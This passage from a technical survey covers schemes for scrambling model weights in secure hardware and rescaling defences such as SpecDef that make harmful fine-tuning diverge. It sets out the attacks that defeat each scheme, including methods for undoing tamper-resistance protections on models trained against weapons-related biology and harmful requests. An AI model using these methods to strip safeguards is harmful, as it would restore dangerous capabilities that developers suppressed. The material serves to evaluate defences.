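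The developer could run ARF separately for each recipient, but each copy would then need its own training run. A patch might still carry over from one copy to another, because it is the difference between a copy's weights before and after tuning, and the displacement that ARF added is in both and cancels out. In a merge, that displacement remains part of the task vector.

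## Tests of shuffled weights when part of the model stays in secure hardware

Developers sometimes want customers to run a model on their own devices without letting them copy it. Many designs for this use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor whose contents even the device's owner can't read. Running a whole language model inside a TEE is slow, so these designs run the large matrix multiplications on an ordinary graphics card. The owner can read everything on the card, so the developer scrambles the weights stored there and keeps the key in the TEE.

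Here the shuffle can be kept secret, which is impossible in an open-weight release. In the earlier three-neuron network, the developer could move the third neuron's incoming weights to the front but leave the outgoing weights in their original order. The card then returns the sums −2, 4 and 6. The TEE puts them back in order and applies ReLU, and the network gives the correct output, 2. A thief who copies the weights without the key gets a network that outputs 26. In a symmetry variant, the developer reorders the outgoing weights too, because each copy has to work as delivered.

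The thief in these studies wants a working copy of a private model, which the developer usually fine-tuned from a public one. Researchers typically give the thief the public model and at most 1 percent as much labelled data as the developer had. They compare the stolen model with one the thief could make by fine-tuning the public model on that data, which would be possible even if the whole private model ran inside the TEE.

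### Shuffled and rescaled weights keep their directions

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight scrambling schemes and found that seven mainly shuffle and rescale the weights. Each neuron's incoming weights form a vector. Shuffling changes the vector's position in the matrix and rescaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction.

Fine-tuning hardly changes a vector's direction either. Wang and colleagues measured an average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of 0.0006 between a fine-tuned vector and its public original, while the closest wrong vector was about 0.80 away.

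Their attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each scrambled vector with the public vector closest to it in direction. It then rescales the scrambled vector to the public one's length and briefly trains the resulting model on the thief's data. They tested it on five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet), using BERT, an image transformer and two sizes of GPT-2. In the models with reported recovery rates, ArrowMatch returned at least 99.98 percent of the vectors to their original positions.

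The stolen models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as models fine-tuned from the public ones, compared with 1.70 times for a thief with the unprotected weights. The largest GPT-2 model classified 95 percent of film reviews correctly. Training directly on its scrambled weights gave about 50 percent, no better than guessing, and fine-tuning the public model gave 67 percent. ArrowMatch reached about 95 percent against all five schemes. Wang and colleagues estimate that attacking one model on all its tasks takes 1 to 2.5 hours on two graphics cards.

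TSQP also trains the private model to be less similar to the public one, much as ARF does to prevent merging. This gave little protection, because the developer can't make the private model very different without making it less accurate.

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a more statistical attack that exposes similar weaknesses. The attack uses the Hungarian algorithm to match shuffled weights to public ones and estimates scaling factors from the spread of the weights. If a scrambled matrix has 25 times the variance of the public one, the developer probably multiplied it by 5. Some schemes instead add large numbers to a few weights, so the attack looks for values that stand out and retrains only those. Against existing schemes, the stolen models were at least 3.37 times as accurate as the thief's fallback. That ratio depends on how badly the fallback does on the chosen tasks,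 so it isn't comparable with the 1.67 for ArrowMatch.

### Hiding the directions

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It replaces each weight vector $w_i$ with

$$w_i' = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

and then shuffles the results. The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ differ between vectors, but the secret vector $v$ is the same for the whole matrix. The TEE can therefore remove the effect of all the added terms with one extra matrix-vector product, which is much cheaper than multiplying by the full matrix.

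ArrowCloak increased the average cosine distance from the public weights to about 0.90, close to the distance of 1 between random vectors. Models stolen with ArrowMatch were then only 1.10 times as accurate as the thief's fallback. Inference took 46 percent longer than with a system that doesn't scramble its weights, but was 2.83 times as fast as running everything in the TEE.

Sharing one secret vector turned out to be a serious weakness. Suppose the developer masks the weight vectors (1, 2, 1) and (3, −1, 2) by adding 40 to the third number of the first and 70 to the third number of the second. The results, (1, 2, 41) and (3, −1, 72), point in almost the same direction, so comparing them with the public vectors reveals little. But the third coordinate now varies far more than the others, so a thief can detect the mask, ignore that coordinate, and match (1, 2) and (3, −1) instead.

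Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used this idea to break ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Their attack, ArrowRevelio, uses a singular value decomposition to find the shared direction, which in practice is a blend of all the coordinates. It removes that direction from both the public and the scrambled weights, then matches what remains. On six combinations of model and task, it recovered between 99.92 and 100 percent of the order. It needed no labelled data or access to the running model, and took about 11.5 seconds for BERT.

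The stolen classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attack restores each vector of 768 weights by estimating its scale and the amount of mask in it, then undoing both. Fitting only these two numbers can remove very little of the fine-tuning from the vector.

Like MergeBarrier, ArrowCloak came with a security argument based on learning with errors. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction, because Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem and didn't show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. The argument also relies on the fine-tuning changes looking like sufficiently large random noise. All 73 protected layers of BERT passed the statistical checks for this, but ArrowRevelio still recovered their entire order.

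#### Using more secret directions

A developer could add a blend of several secret vectors instead of a multiple of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose masks have 768 dimensions. The table shows how often the stolen model agreed with the original on a two-way classification task. The last column gives the TEE's extra arithmetic as a share of the arithmetic it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

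| Secret directions | Order recovered | Agreement with original | Extra work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the thief can't separate the mask from the weights in two thirds of the space, and the stolen model does no better than guessing. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics card. Even this mask doesn't hide the order of the vectors, because the remaining 256 dimensions are enough to match them.

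#### How closely related the public model has to be

ArrowRevelio depends heavily on having the right public model. It recovered the whole order when Liu and colleagues gave it the GPT-2 model from which the private one was fine-tuned, but 0.09 percent when they gave it a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained separately. The thief can tell which of several candidates is right, because only that model has one clear match for each vector.

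Wang and colleagues accept that simple shuffling and scaling may be enough to protect a private model that was trained from scratch and has no related public model. Even then, this would protect the developer only from attacks that compare weights.

### Reusing secrets

Xiong and colleagues' own defence, also called LoRO, adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. It builds these masks for all the layers from a few shared factors, so that the secrets fit in the TEE's small memory. In their tests, it reduced the stolen models' accuracy to 0.94 times that of the thief's fallback. Inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times when everything ran in the TEE.

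Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then broke LoRO, ArrowCloak and three other schemes with one attack, Collapse. The attacker records several scrambled versions of the same weights and compares them. Many designs produce these versions because they scramble the weights again with new secrets every few rounds, which is meant to stop a thief from accumulating observations.

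Suppose each version has a mask with two secret directions, and the thief takes 32 vectors from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 original vectors, the 64 scrambled vectors span only 36 independent directions, 32 from the originals and two from each mask. If the sets share no original vectors, the 64 vectors span 64 directions. By swapping vectors in and out and recounting the independent directions, the thief can work out which vectors correspond across the two versions without using a public model.

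Collapse uses four aligned versions to remove the masks. It then compares the result with the public model to find the original order and scales, and trains the recovered model a little. For each of the five schemes, the stolen models' average accuracy across ten combinations of model and task was between 90.3 and 90.6 percent. Stealing the unprotected weights gave 91.1 percent, and fine-tuning the public model gave 62.5 percent.

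Zhou and colleagues also proved that combining these operations can't produce a new kind of protection. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, two scalings to one scaling, and so on. So any practical sequence of shuffles, scalings, low-rank masks and changes to a few weights is equivalent to using each once. They also attacked this combined scheme, and the stolen models averaged 90.0 percent.

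Their proposed remedy makes each scrambled vector a blend of two original ones and also blends the rows of the matrix. The Collapse attack then did no better on average than fine-tuning the public model. However, they didn't adapt the attack to the new scheme, so this is weak evidence that the scheme would resist future attacks. Wang, Guan and colleagues, who propose another design in *SLIM*, say that schemes with security guarantees have so far been slow and that the efficient ones have been insecure.

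#### Precomputed noise

A thief can sometimes succeed without a public model. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE shuffles some of the data it sends to the graphics card and adds random noise so that the owner can't see the order. The TEE must later subtract the noise's effect on the result, and calculating this effect from scratch requires a full multiplication inside the TEE. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured a wait of 187 seconds for the first word from LLaMA-3 8B with fresh noise, and 3.6 seconds with a shortcut.

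The shortcut is to prepare, for example, ten noise vectors and their effects in advance, and mix them in random proportions each time. The noise looks different every time but always lies in the same ten-dimensional space. The weakness is easy to see with a single prepared vector. Suppose the thief makes the TEE process (0, 0, 0) and gets (2, 2, 4). This output is all noise, so the noise is always a multiple of (1, 1, 2). The thief then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 4, 6), which is three times (1, 1, 2) plus (0, 1, 0). The shuffle therefore moves the first number to the second position.

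With ten noise vectors and the 14,336 neurons in a layer of LLaMA-3 8B, this takes 14,346 queries. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets in about 6.2 minutes in a simulation of the protocol, using a single-threaded program. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt LLaMA model scored 82.34 percent on school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and no longer needed the TEE.

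The attack always failed when the thief had fewer noise samples than there were prepared vectors, and always worked once the samples covered the whole noise space. Preparing more vectors only slowed the attack proportionally. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack requires the thief to control the device while the model runs and to choose what enters the TEE's shuffling step. It would also fail if the TEE generated fresh noise each time.

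Saini and colleagues used the same weakness against SOTER and TSQP, where the TEE mixes hidden test inputs with real ones to check that the graphics card is computing correctly. If the TEE builds its tests from ten prepared inputs, a thief can learn to recognise the tests, return correct results for them and tamper with the rest.

### When the recipient has the whole model

ArrowMatch's comparison carries over directly to fully released weights, where the Anchor-Guided Attack already uses much the same one.

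The recipient of a symmetry variant already has a working model and only needs to know where a patch belongs, whereas a thief has to restore the weights well enough to get a working model. For shuffled neurons, the relevant figure for the recipient is therefore the share of vectors matched, which stayed near 100 percent even when masks had ruined the stolen model.

The stronger ways of hiding directions don't work for open-weight models, because they need a TEE to reverse them. If an open-weight developer added a mask like ArrowCloak's or blended the neurons, the model would also need a component to reverse this, and the recipient could read that component. Rotating the residual stream changes every direction without needing a TEE, but the recipient can work out the rotation from the embedding table.

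Several variants of one model resemble the repeated scramblings that Collapse compares, except that the variants have no masks to remove. The attack on precomputed noise has no equivalent for released models, because they don't add secret noise to their data.

A developer could keep a model's weights secret by releasing the model to run only on secure hardware. Some server graphics cards, such as Nvidia's H100, can now protect the weights while running the model at close to full speed, which removes the need for scrambling. But recipients could not read, fine-tune or compress the weights for themselves, so this would not be an open-weight release.

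## Experiments with rescalings that make fine-tuning fail

Reordering a model's neurons doesn't make it harder to train, but rescaling its weights can, because it changes the gradients. A developer could choose scaling factors that make fine-tuning slow or unstable. If this worked even against people who knew about it, rescaling could obstruct training recipes as well as patches.

### How rescaling changes a training step

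Suppose a network with a single neuron has an incoming weight $w_1=2$ and an outgoing weight $w_2=3$, so it outputs 6 for an input of 1. The desired output is 7, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate (the multiple of the gradient that each step subtracts) is 0.01. The gradient for each weight is the error, −1, times the other weight. The table shows one step of plain gradient descent on this network and on a copy whose developer multiplied $w_1$ by 10 and divided $w_2$ by 10.

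| | Original | Rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2, 3 | 20, 0.3 |
| Gradient | −3, −2 | −0.3, −20 |
| Weights after one step | 2.03, 3.02 | 20.003, 0.5 |
| The same weights at the original scale | 2.03, 3.02 | 2.0003, 5 |
| New output | 6.13 | 10.00 |

In the rescaled copy, the gradient for $w_1$ is 10 times smaller because $w_2$ is 10 times smaller. Converting the step back to the original scale divides it by 10 again, so $w_1$ moves 100 times less than in the original. For $w_2$, both effects are reversed, and it moves 100 times more. With a factor of $\alpha$ instead of 10, the step for $w_1$ shrinks by a factor of $\alpha^2$ and the step for $w_2$ grows by the same factor.

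The rescaled copy overshoots the target of 7. Its next two outputs are about −2 and 34, so the error roughly triples at every step and training diverges.

Rescaling has a smaller effect with Adam, because Adam's first step moves both weights by about 0.01. The rescaled weights become 20.01 and 0.31, or 2.001 and 3.1 at the original scale. Without rescaling, they would have become 2.01 and 3.01. At the original scale, rescaling therefore makes the step 10 times smaller for $w_1$ and 10 times larger for $w_2$, which is a factor of $\alpha$ instead of the $\alpha^2$ for plain gradient descent.

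### Sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the same kind of rescaling to examine some researchers' view that networks handle new examples better if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, whose entries are large where the loss curves sharply. They proved that rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network as sharp as one likes without changing the network's function. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network handles new examples.

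Sharpness limits the learning rate because gradient descent diverges along a direction if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature in that direction. In the example, the curvature for $w_2$ is $w_1^2$, which rescaling raises from 4 to 400. The limit falls from 0.5 to 0.005, so a learning rate of 0.01 becomes too high.

A lower learning rate can fix this. At 0.0025, the rescaled copy reaches an output of 7.00 in one step, faster than the original did at 0.01. But $w_1$ hardly moves. Converted back to the original scale, it changes by 0.000075, 400 times less than in the original network's step. This doesn't matter here because changing $w_2$ is enough. In a large network, a few very sharp directions can force a learning rate so low that the other weights barely change.

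### SpecDef

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues turn this into a defence called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. It enlarges the top singular values of some weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. If $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, SpecDef multiplies the largest entries of $\Sigma$ by a factor $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$. It then inserts a compensating layer $C$ after the enlarged matrix $W'$:

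$$W'=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top,\qquad C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top,\qquad CW'=W.$$

Suppose $W$ multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves another unchanged. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, $W'$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3,000 and $C$ divides it by 1,000. The model's outputs stay the same, but $C$ receives a much larger input, so a tiny change to $C$ has a large effect. SpecDef uses an extra layer because a scaling factor can't pass through the activation functions in most language models to the next matrix. Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

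The paper's proof that SpecDef increases sharpness seems to have a gap. It uses a part of the Hessian that contains the product of $C$ and $W'$, which SpecDef doesn't change. But the parts that involve changes to $C$ do grow, and the paper's numerical checks on small networks confirm this.

#### Results on language models

Rosati and colleagues mainly tested SpecDef on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, enlarging the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They tried two attacks, both using full fine-tuning. One retrained a model on questions about biology relevant to weapons, after an earlier procedure had suppressed that knowledge. The other trained a model to answer harmful requests. The researchers used AdamW, a common version of Adam, at five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003, with three runs at each.

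An attack counted as successful if the model scored above 60 percent on the harmful task. A run counted as diverged if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, since an attacker has little use for a broken model.

| Multiplier | Retraining on weapons-related biology | Training to answer harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | succeeded in 26–120 steps | succeeded in 40–293 steps |
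| 1,000 | every run diverged at four of the five rates | some runs diverged at every rate |
| 10,000 | every run diverged | every run diverged at one rate, some at the others |
| 1,000,000 | every run diverged | every run diverged |

Most of the runs that diverged had done so by the first check, after ten steps. By comparison, all ten earlier defences in the study failed at one or more learning rates. SpecDef also worked on gpt-oss-20b with low-rank adapters, where every run diverged at a multiplier of 10,000.

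The researchers also tried three optimisers that might handle sharp directions better. Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000.

Before fine-tuning, the altered models performed almost exactly like the originals. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on four standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

#### Weak multipliers and low learning rates

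A small multiplier can make an attack easier. At the lowest learning rate, training an unaltered model to answer harmful requests took 293 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs stopped after 33 steps on average, some because training diverged and others because the attack succeeded. Rosati and colleagues also applied a multiplier of 10 to models with seven other defences, all of which had withstood 510 steps of training. Six of those defences then failed within 200 steps on average.

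A lower learning rate may also get around SpecDef. The researchers tested an image generator that could no longer imitate Van Gogh. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 didn't restore the style. At 0.000001, its pictures seem to have come about as close to the reference images as an unprotected model's did. A multiplier of one million prevented this at every rate tested, down to 0.0000001.

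The language-model tests didn't include learning rates below 0.000001 because unaltered models learned too slowly at those rates. But an altered model takes larger effective steps in its enlarged directions, so it might still learn at rates too low for the original. The evidence that rescaling prevents fine-tuning is strongest for someone who uses ordinary settings and doesn't investigate why training failed.

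### What it costs to undo

The simplest way to undo SpecDef is to multiply each compensating layer by the matrix before it, which restores $W$. In the example, dividing by 1,000 after multiplying by 3,000 is the same as multiplying by 3. Combining the layers takes about 840 billion multiplications for each of the largest matrices that SpecDef altered in Llama-3.1-8B, which a modern graphics card can do in less than a second. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this and that they did not try to hide the compensating layers.

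They also prove a limit that would apply even if a developer could prevent this. Under standard assumptions about the data and activation functions, only the weight matrices can make a network arbitrarily sharp. An attacker can split a matrix with an enormous singular value into several matrices with moderate ones, for example by replacing one stretch by 1,000,000 with three successive stretches by 100. Splitting each of $n$ altered layers into $k$ factors reduces the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ and adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers.

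This favours the attacker, because even a huge increase in the multiplier adds only a little to the attacker's work. When SpecDef altered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker could undo a multiplier of 100,000 by adding one layer, one million by adding two, and one billion by adding three.

Altering every layer increases the resources this kind of attack needs, because the moderate stretches that remain multiply each other through the network. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model that SpecDef itself enlarged to 876 million. For a multiplier of 100,000, undoing the change took about 4 times as many parameters as the enlarged model had, rising to 6 times for one million and 10 times for ten million. These ratios are rough, since the 4.99 billion parameters reported for the largest version are only about 6 times 876 million. A training step then took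 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

These requirements might discourage someone with a single graphics card, but they apply only if the attacker can't merge the layers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little computing power, but can't protect against capable ones.

#### Rescaling without extra layers

A developer can avoid inserting layers, and so leave no extra layer to merge, by using pairs of matrices that already have no activation function between them, such as the value and output matrices in an attention head. But Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, point out that the holder can still rebalance the pair. The holder multiplies the two matrices, takes the singular value decomposition of the product, and builds two new matrices that each get the square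 root of every singular value. In the one-neuron example, the weights 20 and 0.3 have a product of 6, so both become $\sqrt6$, or about 2.45. This takes very little compute and doesn't require knowing the developer's factors.

A developer might instead try to train a model into a sharp region, so that no simple rescaling would undo the change. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, training it to become sharper while keeping its outputs the same. They tried 29 weightings of these two goals and three learning rates, but no run got close to what a plain rescaling achieves immediately.

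They therefore gave up on symmetries and developed DLR-Lock, which replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of more than 100 thin layers that approximates it. Training then takes more memory or computation, because it has to store or recompute the values at every layer. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, reaching the locked model's best loss took at least 6.4 times as much computation as reaching the same loss with the original. The replacement also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. Someone could undo the lock by training ordinary blocks to replace the chains, which takes about as much computation as the locking did, and then share the unlocked model.

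### Smaller rescalings can slow or speed up training

Rescaling can affect an attacker without making training diverge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested milder factors on two models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons, and the other on unfiltered data. Earlier work had found that the first model learned this material more slowly in fine-tuning.

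The researchers multiplied the query weights by a factor and divided the key weights by the same factor, then trained all the weights with stochastic gradient descent for 293 steps. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the step counts, which are medians.

| Model | Query factor | Steps to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
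| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With a factor of 8, the filtered model learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. With a factor of 1/24, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one. Results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In a single comparison on a small BERT model that had undergone unlearning, a factor of 32 cut the number of steps needed to relearn the task from 280 to 25.

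An attacker can rescale the model before training, which limits what a developer can guarantee about fine-tuning. Suppose a developer guarantees that fine-tuning takes at least a certain number of steps, based on a property that rescaling doesn't change. The guarantee then has to hold for every equivalent copy, so the guaranteed minimum can't exceed the number of steps the fastest copy needs. A developer therefore gains little by releasing a slow copy if the attacker can easily convert it to a faster one.

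### A different rescaling for each recipient

Giving each recipient a different rescaling would stop patches from working directly on other copies. A patch made for one copy could do almost nothing to another, or wreck it. Suppose one recipient's copy of the one-neuron network has weights (20, 0.3) and another's has (0.02, 300). Both output 6. Adding 0.05 to the outgoing weight raises the first copy's output to 7, but the second copy's only to 6.001. To reach 7, the second copy needs a patch that adds 50, which would raise the first copy's output to 1,006.

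Converting the patch requires only the ratio of the two scales (1,000 here), which recipients can recover by comparing matched neurons. Each recipient can also rebalance their own copy without comparing it with the other. In the example, both weights in each copy then equal $\sqrt6$, so the same patch works on both copies.

Giving each recipient different factors also adds no protection against training recipes. A recipe can begin by merging any extra layers and rebalancing the weights. The same program works for every recipient, so the attacker has to write it only once. If the developer has also published an unaltered model, a recipient can read the normal scales from it.

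Random rescaling factors could weaken the protection compared with giving everyone the same carefully chosen copy. Some recipients would probably get copies that are easier to fine-tune, and any of them could upload theirs for others to use.

Rescaling may be more useful against accidental tampering, because training would diverge before it produced a usable model. Every recipient could have the same copy for this purpose. But SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning, and Rosati and colleagues found that quantising an altered model made it numerically unstable. Honest users who want to adapt or compress the model would therefore also need to undo the rescaling, and once somebody published a tool for them, attackers could use it.
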